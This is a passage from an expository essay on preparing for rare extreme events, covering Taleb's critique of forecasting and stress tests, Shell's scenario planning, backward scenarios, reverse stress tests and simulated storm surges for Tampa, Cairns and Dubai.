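The effect on expected losses is even larger. Suppose that every accident in some industry costs at least $1 million and that an insurer covers the part of each accident's cost above $100 million. Its expected payment per accident is $10,000 if α is 2 but only $50 if α is 3. An insurer that charges a fair price based on an α of 3 will collect one two-hundredth of what it needs if α is actually 2.

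Some of the spread in Taleb's 40,000 estimates may reflect real differences between markets rather than error. But an error of one unit is still realistic. Even forty years of daily Dow Jones data gave a confidence interval almost two units wide, and epidemic researchers have far less data.

### Why no extreme event is typical

In Mediocristan, people who know that an extreme event has happened can tell roughly how extreme it was. Taleb's example is the human lifespan. A woman of 79 in a developed country can expect to live about another 10 years, but at 90 she can expect only 4.7. If we know only that a person is over 100, a guess of 102 or 103 will be close.

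Under a power law the margin doesn't shrink. When α is greater than 1, the average size of all events larger than some threshold K is

K · α / (α − 1)

However high the threshold is, events above it average 1.5 times its size with α = 3 and twice its size with α = 2. Taleb's price data show a similar pattern. He measured price changes in units of each series' average deviation. Upward moves of more than 5 units averaged 6.5 units, those of more than 10 averaged 13.9, and those of more than 20 averaged 35.9, though there were only six moves in the last group. Under a bell curve, moves of more than 10 units would average barely more than 10.

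People can correctly predict an event and still be unprepared for its scale. According to Taleb, many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted how large it would be. The investment bank Morgan Stanley foresaw a credit crisis before 2008 but needed a rescue because it had underestimated how bad the crisis would be. Banks' standard risk measure, value at risk, has the same flaw. A bank may correctly calculate that it has a 99 percent chance of losing no more than $1 million without knowing whether the remaining 1 percent means a loss of $10 million or $100 million.

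### The attack on scenario analysis

Taleb calls scenario analysis and stress testing a "sucker's method". A stress test assumes a crisis of a particular size, usually based on past crises. If crises have no typical size, a bank that passes the test may still fail in a slightly larger crisis.

He also argues that past extremes don't predict later ones. For each of his 43 series, he added up the price changes beyond 7 percent in one year, compared the total with the next year's, and found no relationship. The average size of ordinary changes did predict the average in the following period. The worst year on record is therefore a poor guide for planners preparing for the next bad year.

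This finding depends on the time scale. Makridakis and Taleb report that between 15 September and 1 December 2008, more than half of the Dow's daily changes were larger than three standard deviations. One extreme day that autumn strongly suggested that more would follow within weeks. The finding also comes only from market prices, so it is a strong objection to stress tests that copy the last crash but a weak one to scenarios built by reasoning about causes. Taleb also dismisses those scenarios as products of a "make sense" theory, but he offers no comparable data against them.

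His other complaint is about psychology. *Taleb on the Limitations of Risk Management* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an interview in which he says that people overestimate the probability of the scenarios they discuss and neglect the rest. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War to stop another German invasion, which failed in the next war. If he is right, scenarios can mislead people even where tails are thin.

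### Spare capacity and limited losses

Planners usually can't change how often extreme events happen or how large they are, so Taleb advises planners to change their exposure to them. One way is redundancy, which means keeping more money, equipment or capacity than they normally need. He points out that people have two kidneys and two lungs, although a designer who cared only about efficiency might have left out the spares. A company with idle cash earns less in ordinary years but can survive a bad forecast, and may be able to buy assets cheaply in a crash. Debt has the opposite effect, because a loss that a company without debt would survive can ruin a borrower.

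Another way to protect against such events is to limit the largest possible loss, which Taleb calls clipping. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Taleb's *Antifragile*, oil costs $10 and an investor pays $1 for an option, the right to buy it at $10 a year later. However far the price falls, the investor loses only $1. Taleb's "barbell" strategy applies the same idea to a whole portfolio. An investor who puts 90 percent in short-term government debt and 10 percent in very risky assets cannot lose much more than 10 percent, and still gains if one of the risky assets does extremely well.

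With limits of this kind, a company knows the worst case but not the odds. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example caps its payment at $100 million per accident. Its expected payment is still $5,000 if α is 2 and about $38 if α is 3, so it has no better idea of what to charge. Clipping protects a company from ruin only if it limits the total loss, because, as Taleb concedes, an insurer with many capped policies can lose almost as much as one without caps if a single event triggers many claims.

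Makridakis and Taleb generalize this, arguing that people should base decisions on how large a forecast error could be and how it would affect them, not just on the forecast.

### A measure of fragility

To follow that rule, planners need some way to tell how badly a forecast error would hurt. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, proposed a simple one. They take an existing stress test with a shock of size x, run it again with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger shock, and calculate

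H = [f(x − d) + f(x + d)] / 2 − f(x)

where f is the result of the test and d is the change in the shock. Suppose that a bank would lose 2, 5 and 20 (in billions of dollars, say) at three evenly spaced shocks. Then

H = (2 + 20) / 2 − 5 = 6

An H of 6 means that losses accelerate as the shock grows. If they rose in a straight line, as 2, 5 and 8 do, H would be zero. Testing a single scenario can therefore be misleading. A bank that tests only the middle shock expects to lose 5, but if the real shock is equally likely to be the smaller or the larger one, its average loss is 11. A bank or government is fragile if H is positive when f measures losses or debt, or negative when f measures profit or capital.

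H can still detect accelerating losses when the model's estimates of those losses are wrong. Taleb and colleagues compare it to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape measure, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. If the model in the example understated every loss by 1, the losses would be 1, 4 and 19, and H would still be 6. If it understated every loss by half, H would be 3, which is too low but still a warning. The method can fail if the model overstates losses at one shock and understates them at another, and it fails if the model leaves out whatever makes the losses accelerate.

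Losses often grow disproportionately with size. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had built up a position of about $70 billion in share index futures. The bank sold the whole position within three days, which pushed prices down, and it lost €6.4 billion. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion each, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less in total.

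They tried the measure on 12 large American banks, using a scenario of almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016. The bank that lost the second most capital in the ordinary stress test ranked only eighth or tenth for fragility, depending on which shocks they varied. Another bank ranked seventh in the ordinary test but first or second for fragility. Its result looked tolerable, but a slightly worse recession would have hurt it disproportionately. They also tested the public debt of seven countries and found all seven fragile. In the most fragile country, a further large fall in growth raised the ratio of debt to national income by 80 percentage points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by only 63.

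These rankings describe how the banks and countries behave in the models. The scenario ran to 2016, so in 2012 nobody could check whether the banks with the worst scores would do worse in reality. The bank model also assumed that borrowing costs rise faster as a bank's capital falls, which built in some of the acceleration.

The measure is also hard to reconcile with Taleb's attack on scenarios, because calculating it requires someone to choose a scenario, including the kind of shock and its rough size. H improves a stress test by showing what lies just beyond the chosen scenario, but a bank that never considers a run on its deposits will not find out that it is fragile to one.

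### Replies from scenario planners

Stephen Millett, a consultant who helps companies plan for the future, reviewed the second edition of *The Black Swan* under the title *In a fowl mood* (2010). He accepts much of Taleb's criticism of statistical forecasting but argues that Taleb misunderstands scenarios. Scenario planners describe several alternative futures in words and don't predict a single number. Goodwin and Wright make the same point in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, writing that "a scenario is not a forecast" and that any one scenario has a vanishingly small chance of coming true in detail. A set of scenarios is meant to mark out the range of futures that an organisation should be ready for.

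This answers the statistical part of Taleb's criticism well, because an error in α has no effect when no probabilities are stated. It answers his point about size less well, since a set of scenarios may include a financial crisis but not one as severe as the crisis that arrives. It doesn't answer the psychological complaint at all, because people may treat a scenario as a forecast even when told not to.

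Millett also thinks that Taleb underrates long-term trends, which change slowly because they depend on laws, institutions and habits. That is a fair defence of ordinary planning, but Millett concedes that trends can't be used to predict the breaks that worry Taleb.

Others have tried to combine the two approaches. *Preparing for the future* (Derbyshire and Wright, 2014) criticises intuitive logics, the most common method of scenario planning, in which people build a few causal stories from the most important and most uncertain forces. Derbyshire and Wright argue that the emphasis on causes gives planners too much faith in early warnings. Planners who have written a story in which one event leads to another will see the first as a sign of the second, although events could unfold in many other ways. Derbyshire and Wright propose an "antifragile" method that leaves causes out, named after Taleb's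 word for things that gain from disorder. Planners can use it instead of scenario planning or alongside it.

In this kind of planning, a manufacturer might ask how it would survive three months without its main factory, without deciding whether a fire, a flood or a strike would close it. *Expect the unexpected*, an article on Risk.net, quotes a similar argument from Taleb. He says that nobody can compute the probabilities of very rare events, but that their effects on us are much easier to work out.

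Leaving out causes saves planners from having to guess how an event will happen, but it also removes useful information. A flood that closes a factory may also close its suppliers and block the roads, whereas a fire probably won't. Planners who ignore the cause can't tell which of their backups would fail at the same time, and they can't act to prevent the event. Derbyshire and Wright themselves later kept causes in their method and considered more kinds of them, in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis* (2016). They draw on Aristotle's account of several kinds of cause because they think scenario planners concentrate too much on one kind, the "efficient" cause that sets a change in motion.

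### What protection costs and what to protect against

The most practical objection to Taleb's view is that protection costs money. Goodwin and Wright note that redundancy raises costs and limits how fully a company can use its resources. *Antifragility as a design criterion for modelling dynamic systems* (de Bruijn, Größler and Videira, 2020) reports a simulation study in which an antifragile version of the model did better than a merely robust one when extreme events struck. It still concludes that antifragility can't always be achieved and shouldn't always be the aim.

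Planners need the probabilities that Taleb wants to avoid in order to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. It pays for itself on average if the chance of the loss is more than 1 in 1,000 a year. A planner who can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 can't tell whether the safeguard is worth buying. Planners face the same difficulty when they decide how much protection to buy. Taleb mentions that Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average trading volume on one day in August 2007, and asks whether 29 times would have broken the system. But a bank prepared for 30 times its usual volume could ask the same question about 60 times.

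Taleb argues that people don't need a probability when the stakes are high enough. They need evidence of safety before taking the risk, and can refuse to drink water without proof that it is poisonous, or to play Russian roulette without proof that the gun is loaded. This is persuasive when the loss would be ruinous and the precaution is easy, as it is when there is other water to drink. It gives less guidance to a government that faces dozens of possible catastrophes and can't afford to guard against them all.

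Goodwin and Wright looked at advice to prepare for a portfolio of crises, including those that seem unlikely. They found that its proponents had neither weighed the costs against the benefits nor offered a systematic way to rank the crises. They suggest checking whether each major decision is flexible, diversified and insurable. This approach favours protection that helps in many crises and doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular one.

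General protection has limits, though. Cash reserves help a company through a recession, a lawsuit or a fire, but they don't provide a vaccine or a flood barrier. Warning people on the beach before the tsunami of December 2004, one of Taleb's own examples, would have required someone to think of a tsunami in the Indian Ocean beforehand and take it seriously enough to pay for sensors and sirens.

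## The scenario planners' view: imagine several futures and widen them on purpose

Scenario planners try to get people to think of particular dangers, such as a tsunami, early enough to prepare for them. But an ordinary scenario exercise tends to produce futures the participants already have in mind, which leaves out most grey swans, so planners have developed several procedures to widen the range of futures.

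### From RAND to Shell

The method grew out of American military planning. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) traces its written form to the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Its best-known advocate there was Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on nuclear strategy. Kahn left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell was an early client, according to Turnbull's history *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), which draws on Wack's papers and British government archives.

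Shell set up a long-term planning activity in 1965. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023) write that the company based it on Kahn's method, but its beginnings were also improvised. Ted Newland, who started it, recalled that Shell gave him a small cubicle and told him to think about the future, with no real indication of what it wanted. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), who both used to work at Shell, tell this story in *Living in the Futures*.

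Pierre Wack, an economist from Shell's French company, joined Newland in London in 1971. They asked only that each scenario be plausible, whereas American planners had come to assign probabilities to theirs and a separate French school concentrated on futures that people ought to bring about. Shell's existing planning system covered the next six years and was based on the assumption that the oil business would keep growing as before.

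### What Shell foresaw before the 1973 oil shock

Shell's reputation for scenarios rests on the oil crisis of 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo and the price of oil quadrupled. The magazine strategy+business credits scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of that crisis, the 1979 price shock, the fall of the Soviet Union and other events. Shell (2013) calls 1973 a "scenario success" in a booklet about its scenarios. Wack (1985) gives a more modest account in *Scenarios*, an article in the Harvard Business Review.

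Wack's team started with the interests of each oil-producing country. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but at the output Western companies expected, it would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. Indonesia had a large population and needed the money, but it had far less oil. The team concluded that the countries able to meet the growing demand had little reason to do so, and that they would hold back oil and raise prices.

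In September 1972, Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. Three started from a disruption of supply and differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the resulting problems. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, and Wack used them to show managers what would have to happen for their optimism to be justified. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers who were happy to exhaust their reserves, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of finding enough oil. Even if there were only three regions, and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all three would have been 0.3³, or less than 3 percent.

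This was a clever way to present a neglected event, because managers who doubted that a shock was coming could see how many things had to go right to prevent it.

The scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, when producers and oil companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement, but it came in October 1973, after war broke out between Israel and its neighbours. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the following months. He decided that his job was to change how managers saw the oil market, and that a well-written document was not enough. In 1973, his team presented the disruption as certain and added two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could see how much they would regret preparing too early.

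The record therefore supports less than the popular account claims. Shell described a shock of the right kind a year beforehand and had sound reasons for expecting it, but thought it would come two years later than it did. Before it tried scenarios, Shell had concluded from earlier studies that the market would turn in favour of producers, and it turned to scenarios partly because its planning system couldn't accommodate that conclusion. Other oil companies also warned governments about shortages.

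Scholars disagree about how much effect the scenarios had. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they affected Shell's operations and attributes much of Wack's reputation to later self-promotion. Turnbull accepts part of this criticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios influenced the company, whose leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. Turnbull adds that Shell wanted to influence those governments because it feared nationalisation and interference in its business. A scenario written to persuade people may still be accurate, but its success in persuading them is not evidence that it is.

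The success of 1973 didn't make the scenario team secure. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell's top managers largely ignored its work in the 1980s, and that the company has come close to ending scenario planning at least three times.

### Why not simply forecast?

Goodwin and Wright compared how well scenario planning and seven forecasting methods cope with six common causes of bad forecasts. Three causes concern data. There may be few past cases, the cases may be out of date or contain no extremes, or the forecaster may fit the wrong distribution to them. The other three concern thinking. Forecasters may assume a false cause, rely on biased judgement, or see the problem from only one point of view, which Goodwin and Wright call frame blindness.

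Frame blindness matters most for grey swans, because a forecaster who hasn't thought of an event can't estimate its probability. Most of the seven forecasting methods don't address it. A statistical model covers only the variables somebody put into it. In a prediction market, where people bet on future events, someone must think of an event and write a contract on it before anyone can bet. Experts who forecast by analogy look for similar past cases, so they may overlook anything that has never happened.

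The Delphi method does somewhat better. Experts make separate forecasts, see one another's forecasts anonymously and revise their own over several rounds. Goodwin and Wright cite a review of studies comparing Delphi with averaging the forecasts of people who had no contact. Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Panellists can also alert one another to overlooked dangers if they exchange reasons, but in most applications they have exchanged only numbers.

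Goodwin and Wright conclude that all the methods, including scenario planning, have serious weaknesses with rare events. They also found little evidence that scenario planning makes companies more successful. The only study on that question had responses from 22 water companies and 25 IT consultancies, which they considered too few to support even tentative conclusions.

### Intuitive logics, step by step

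Scenario planners have published many versions of intuitive logics, with anywhere from five to fifteen or more steps, but most follow roughly the same course:

1. The participants, usually managers from one organisation, agree on a focal question and a horizon year. They often ask whether the organisation will survive and prosper over the next ten years or so.
2. They list the forces that could affect the answer, under headings such as politics, economics, technology and law. Some forces are nearly certain, such as the ageing of a population, and others are uncertain, such as the result of an election.
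3. They draw arrows from causes to effects and group connected forces into clusters that are largely independent of one another.
4. They rank the clusters by their impact on the organisation and by how uncertain that impact is, and choose the two that score highest on both.
5. They choose two contrasting outcomes for each of the two clusters.
6. They combine these outcomes into four scenarios. Small groups then write a story for each one that leads from the present to the horizon year.
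7. They test the organisation's strategies against each of the four stories.

Wack illustrated the nearly certain forces with heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can predict high water at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares in about a week. Planners look for similar cases in business and politics, where the cause has already happened but most of the effects are still to come.

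In the last step, participants may simply give each strategy ticks and crosses. Wright and colleagues describe more careful ways to do it, one of which uses regret, the gap between a strategy's result and that of the best strategy in the same scenario. Suppose that an oil company must decide whether to build a refinery, and that its planners estimate the following profits and losses in millions of dollars:

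| | Demand keeps growing | Supply is disrupted | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 100 | −200 | 220 |
| **Wait** | 60 | 20 | 40 |

If demand keeps growing, a company that waits will earn 40 less than one that builds the refinery now. If supply is disrupted, a company that has built it will be 220 worse off than one that waited. Planners who want to minimize their largest regret will therefore wait, and they don't need probabilities to decide this. But their choice depends on which scenarios they include. If they leave out the disruption, building now has no regret, so they will build.

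Wilkinson and Kupers write that the four-story design was never central at Shell, though many people associate it with the company. They say that Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted it as a consultant. Wack tried it in an early experiment in France, where he combined a large or small supply of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil market, but he found that the resulting strategies were obvious and gave managers little help. Shell's planners later wrote sets of three scenarios, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so two became the norm from 1989.

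Four stories also can't cover the possibilities well. If the participants find ten clusters with two outcomes each, the outcomes can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. Each story has to represent 256 of these combinations, whichever of the 45 possible pairs of clusters the participants use to build the four stories.

### A mortgage bank before the sub-prime crisis

Goodwin and Wright illustrate the method with a workshop that one of them ran for directors in the residential mortgage business of a major European bank. The directors chose two clusters as the most uncertain and most important. The first, which they named "Interest only timebomb?", concerned borrowers who pay only the interest on their mortgage and must repay the whole loan at the end. As these borrowers grow older, some will have the savings to repay it and others won't. The second was about the future of mortgage brokers, who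 could lose business if more customers bought directly from lenders, including newcomers such as the supermarket chain Tesco.

With one simple choice of outcomes, the four scenarios would look something like this:

| | Brokers keep most of their business | Customers buy direct |
|---|---|---|
| **Most borrowers can repay** | The market stays much as it was | The bank competes with supermarkets for sound borrowers |
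| **Many borrowers can't repay** | The bank designs new loans for older people and sells them through brokers | The bank needs both new loans and a new way to sell them |

The American market in sub-prime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, was then months from collapse, and the British housing market would suffer too. According to Goodwin and Wright, the directors showed no awareness of anything that could lead to this. The bank was even considering increasing its own sub-prime lending. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, add that house prices had risen for 15 years and the directors treated further rises as certain. The directors seriously discussed a mortgage that parents could hand down to their children.

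This story shows how the method can exclude a grey swan, but because the workshop's organisers told it after the crisis, it can't show how often that happens. A fall in house prices would have scored very high on impact. But people who are sure that prices will rise see little uncertainty in them, so a fall would have dropped out at the ranking stage, before anyone wrote a scenario about it. People agree that many neglected events would be serious but regard them as out of the question, so the ranking step, which is meant to direct attention to what matters, tends to remove grey swans.

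### Why the directors missed it

Participants tend to write about what is already on their minds. *Enhancing the scenario method* (Wright and Goodwin, 2009) cites Frances O'Brien's observation that participants regularly choose exchange rates, interest rates and the state of the national economy as their main uncertainties. They also pick whatever has recently been in the news. O'Brien calls this "future myopia".

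Managers in the same industry also tend to share a point of view. In a study that Wright and Goodwin cite, Scottish textile producers regarded other Scottish companies as their main competitors, although foreign companies were a more serious threat. Discussion may not correct such a mistake, because groups spend more time on information that many members have than on what only one knows. Junior managers may also be reluctant to say what their superiors won't like.

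Another part of the diagnosis is that intuitive logics requires a visible chain of causes that starts in the present. At a large British defence company where one of the two researchers ran regular exercises, participants sometimes proposed a meteor strike or an alien invasion. The method excludes both because nothing visible in the present leads to them. Excluding aliens seems sensible, but the same rule can exclude natural disasters, malicious rumours and industrial accidents. The rule explains the bank's case less well, since people could have traced the causes of the sub-prime crisis at the time.

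Derbyshire and Wright's complaint that planners look mostly for triggering events fits the bank better. Wright and colleagues explain that planners could also look for changes in what something is made of, in the rules that govern it, and in the motives of the people involved. With hindsight, looking for each of these would have been useful in the mortgage market, where lenders were bundling loans and selling them on, regulation was loose, and many brokers earned a commission whether or not the borrower could repay.

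Even participants who choose the right variable may keep it within too narrow a range. Goodwin and Wright give the example of scenarios in which British economic growth ranges from −2 to 5 percent. British output fell by more than 4 percent in 2009 and by about 10 percent in 2020, then grew by more than 7 percent in 2021.

### Outsiders and organised disagreement

The simplest remedy is to invite people who know the subject but hold contrary views on the main uncertainties. Scenario planners call them "remarkable people", and they often come from outside the organisation. They can help most early in the exercise, while the participants are still choosing forces and clusters. By 2007, for example, some investors were betting against American mortgage securities, and inviting one of them might have changed the discussion at the bank. However, Goodwin and Wright write that nobody knows whether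 outsiders would have put the crisis on the agenda.

Rowe and colleagues recommend a more systematic comparison of insiders and outsiders, based on work by Meissner and colleagues. Both groups list forces that could affect the organisation and rate each one for impact and uncertainty. A force counts as a blind spot if the outsiders rate it significantly higher on both. This rule may be too strict. If the directors and the outsiders had agreed that a fall in house prices would be very serious, but only the outsiders had thought it possible, the rule would not have flagged it. A large gap in uncertainty alone seems enough reason to discuss a force. The comparison also can't reveal a danger that neither group lists.

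An organisation can also create disagreement among its own people. In devil's advocacy, one subgroup makes a proposal and another criticises its assumptions and recommendations. In dialectical inquiry, the subgroups develop opposing proposals and then debate the assumptions behind them. Goodwin and Wright suggest using such criticism in scenario exercises, with one subgroup attacking another's finished story.

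In an experiment by Schweiger and colleagues, participants thought both methods led to better recommendations and better questioning of assumptions than an ordinary search for consensus did. These are the participants' opinions, so they don't show that the decisions were better. A laboratory experiment by Yaniv offers more objective evidence. Groups whose members had first considered a problem from different perspectives were less influenced by how it was framed than groups whose members had all started from the same perspective.

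Role-playing is apparently an imperfect substitute for real disagreement. Nemeth and colleagues found that people who truly disagree stimulate a wider search for information than people who only play the part. Groups generally dislike genuine dissenters, though they may come to respect those who persist. In staged conflict, criticism can also become personal and make it harder for the group to work together afterwards.

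A critic also starts from the story they are given. Another subgroup at the bank might have shown that the story about brokers was too optimistic without thinking of house prices. Wright and Goodwin therefore suggest that participants also answer a written list of questions about what they have left out. The questions include what boundaries they have set and whether competitors or customers see the matter differently.

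### Working backwards from an extreme result

In a backward scenario, planners start from an extreme outcome and look for a chain of events that could produce it. Wright and Goodwin proposed such a method in 2009. Rowe and colleagues later set it out in six steps and described how a British university used it.

The participants first list the organisation's main objectives, then imagine extremely good and extremely bad results for each. The university wanted better rankings, more students, a higher research rating and a financial surplus. The extremely bad results included a fall below 130th place in a prestigious ranking, the loss of more than 10 percent of its students, and a financial loss of more than 5 percent of turnover.

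Next, the participants look for causes. At the university, they imagined that a new government assessment of teaching would force it to move resources away from research, which brought in much of its income. A poor result would also put off students, while Brexit and stricter immigration policy would reduce the number of overseas postgraduates. Together, these events could cause the large financial loss.

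The participants then look for a different chain of events that leads to the same result. In the university's second chain, the government failed to negotiate an acceptable Brexit deal and collapsed. Labour won the next election by a large majority, abolished tuition fees and replaced them with too little public money.

The fifth step is to consider whether the result could be even more extreme. The participants realised that the second chain could bankrupt many universities, perhaps including their own. When participants decide that a more extreme result is implausible, they stop and write down why, so that others can challenge their reasoning.

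Finally, they name the earliest events in each chain as signposts to watch for, because these would show that a scenario has become more likely. The university's signposts included a growing stalemate in the Brexit negotiations. The participants also decided that universities should already be lobbying Labour for enough money to replace the fees.

Later events followed the second chain only partway. A stalemate over Brexit led to an early election in December 2019, but Labour lost. Labour won a large majority in 2024 and then raised tuition fees. A university that had taken the stalemate as a sign that fees would soon end would have been wrong. The first chain was closer to what happened. Many British universities ran into financial trouble in the mid-2020s, partly because stricter visa rules reduced the number of overseas students.

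The main advantage of working backwards over intuitive logics is that participants consider a cause because it could produce a result that matters to them, whether or not they already regard it as uncertain. Wright and Goodwin give the example of a London taxi firm that gets more customers when underground trains are slow. If average journey times have been stable for months, the owners would see no reason in the data to expect a change. If they worked backwards from an extreme rise or fall in demand, they would find that a 30-minute train journey can't plausibly drop below 20 minutes without new investment. But it could easily become much longer if, for instance, the authorities began searching passengers' bags after a terrorist attack.

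Backward scenarios still depend on what people can think of. Participants may list a few causes and feel that the list is complete, as in the fault-tree experiment. Rowe and colleagues argue that the method would have helped the mortgage bank, because "a collapse in house prices" would have been one of the extreme outcomes. But starting from that outcome gives the directors part of the answer. The bank's objectives were to lend more and gain market share, so the extreme outcome would have been a collapse in its lending. The directors would still have had to think of falling house prices as the cause. They would have had a better chance than in the original workshop, though, because they would have been looking for an explanation of a disaster.

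### The premortem

A premortem applies the same idea to a single plan. In the version that psychologist Gary Klein popularized, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each member spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The members take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all, and then the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because the leader has asked everyone to explain a failure, members with doubts can voice them without challenging the leader.

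Goodwin and Wright mention a similar proposal by Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba for events outside an organisation's control. In this "virtual time-machine", strategists imagine that a rare event has already happened and try to work out what caused it.

Advocates of the premortem often claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for it, citing an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. Wright and Goodwin, describing the same experiment, say only that this change of perspective led people to generate more causes. A longer list of causes isn't necessarily more accurate, and an imagined future event has no true causes to compare the list with. The finding is a good reason to use a premortem to widen a discussion, but it doesn't show that people become 30 percent better at foreseeing what will go wrong.

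### Reverse stress tests

Banks use a numerical form of backward reasoning, the reverse stress test. A bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure, instead of starting from a chosen crisis. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere began to require such tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose that a bank can lose $6 billion before it fails. It loses $0.2 billion for every percent by which house prices fall and $0.5 billion for every percentage point by which unemployment rises. If h is the fall in house prices and u is the rise in unemployment, the bank reaches the point of failure when

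0.2h + 0.5u = 6

An ordinary test might assume that house prices fall by 15 percent and unemployment rises by 3 points. The bank would lose $4.5 billion and pass. The equation shows that the bank would fail if house prices fell by 30 percent with no change in unemployment, or if they fell by 20 percent and unemployment rose by 4 points. Its managers can then discuss what might cause each combination and whether more capital or safer loans would allow the bank to survive it.

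A reverse stress test partly answers Taleb's objection that a bank may pass a stress test and then fail in a slightly larger crisis. The bank looks for the size of crisis that would ruin it, so nobody has to guess how severe the next one will be. The exercise might also have helped the directors of the mortgage bank. Only a few things can ruin a mortgage lender, and a list of them would probably have included falling house prices.

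The managers still have to choose what goes into the equation. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, got into trouble in 2007 because it could no longer borrow enough money in the markets, not because its customers had stopped paying. A test based only on house prices and unemployment would have missed this. The equation also just adds the two kinds of loss together. In a recession they may make each other worse, since people who lose their jobs can't repay their loans by selling houses that have lost their value. The bank would then fail sooner than the equation suggests.

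### Events with no visible cause

Working backwards is of little use for an event whose causes nobody can see. Wright and Goodwin suggest that planners put natural disasters and similar events on a separate list. They can draw it up by brainstorming, consulting specialists, or appointing a "red team" to work out how an enemy could damage the organisation. Planners then shorten the list by judging how likely and how serious each event is. This step has the same problem as the mortgage bank's ranking, because an event that people wrongly consider very unlikely will drop out. It would be safer to keep a few serious events on the list even if planners think they are very unlikely.

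The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), an article from an Australian policy institute, recommends using extreme scenarios for decisions about the next few years and keeping the usual four scenarios mainly for slow trends over 10 to 20 years. Its examples include a solar flare that wipes out satellite communications, a chain of collisions in orbit that destroys all satellite services, and a large accident in synthetic biology. The article calls these events black swans, but they are grey swans because specialists have already described them. It gives no evidence that organisations using extreme scenarios do better than others.

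Its most useful suggestion is that planners consider what they would regret not having done before each event. An action that would help in many of the scenarios is probably worth taking. For example, a way to communicate without satellites would be useful after a solar flare or a chain of collisions in orbit. But planners who think only about this kind of regret could justify almost any safeguard. Wack's phantom scenarios are a useful check, because they made Shell's managers consider how they would regret preparing for a shock that didn't come for another 5 or 15 years.

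## Computing extreme events that history has not yet shown

Scenario planners can only prepare for events that someone has thought of. Where scientists understand how a danger arises, they can use a computer to generate thousands of cases, including some that nobody has recorded or imagined. They can often estimate how likely each one is, too. This works best for weather, because the same laws of physics govern ordinary storms and extreme ones.

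### Building storms from the climate

In *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, the paper that gave the term its physical sense, Lin and Emanuel (2015) estimated how high storm surges could reach in three coastal regions. A storm surge is seawater that a tropical cyclone (also called a hurricane or typhoon, depending on the region) pushes onto the coast. Records of these surges are short. Tampa, Florida, has had two very serious ones, in 1848 and 1921, and no tropical cyclone has ever been observed in the Persian Gulf.

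One could fit a curve to the few recorded storms and extend it, but this is the kind of extrapolation that Taleb distrusts. Lin and Emanuel start from the conditions that produce storms, such as sea temperature, humidity and wind. Scientists have plenty of data on these even where storms are rare. The method has five steps:

1. They take the climate of a period such as 1980 to 2005 from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. For future periods they use climate models.
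2. They scatter weak storms evenly over an ocean basin. The surrounding winds carry each storm along, while a physical model calculates how its strength changes with the heat of the sea, the humidity and the wind shear, which is the difference in wind between one height and another.
3. They keep the storms that pass near the city with winds above 21 metres per second. For Cairns and Dubai, this means within 100 kilometres.
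4. They put the wind and pressure of each storm into a second model, which calculates how high the water rises given the shape of the coast and seabed.
5. They turn the results into exceedance probabilities, the chances that a surge will pass given heights in any one year.

The last step needs only a little mathematics. If storms arrive at random, f times a year on average, and P(H > h) is the share of storms whose surge H is higher than h, then the chance of at least one such surge in a year is

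1 − e^(−f · P(H > h)) ≈ f · P(H > h)

Lin and Emanuel simulated 7,800 storms for Tampa, where f is 0.36 storms a year, so their sample represents about 21,700 years of storms. Only 1 storm in 3,600, or about two in the whole sample, exceeds the surge level that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year. Because so few storms determine the answer, Lin and Emanuel still fit a curve to the largest surges, but they have far more extreme cases to fit than the historical record contains.

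These 21,700 years all have the climate of 1980 to 2005. A "10,000-year surge" therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year in that climate, which nobody expects to last 10,000 years.

### Tampa, Cairns and Dubai

The table gives the surge heights in metres for three annual probabilities.

| City | Simulated storms | Storms per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
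| **Tampa** | 7,800 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 4.6 | about 6 |
| **Cairns** | 2,400 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| **Dubai** | 3,100 | 0.037 | very small | 1.9 | about 4 |

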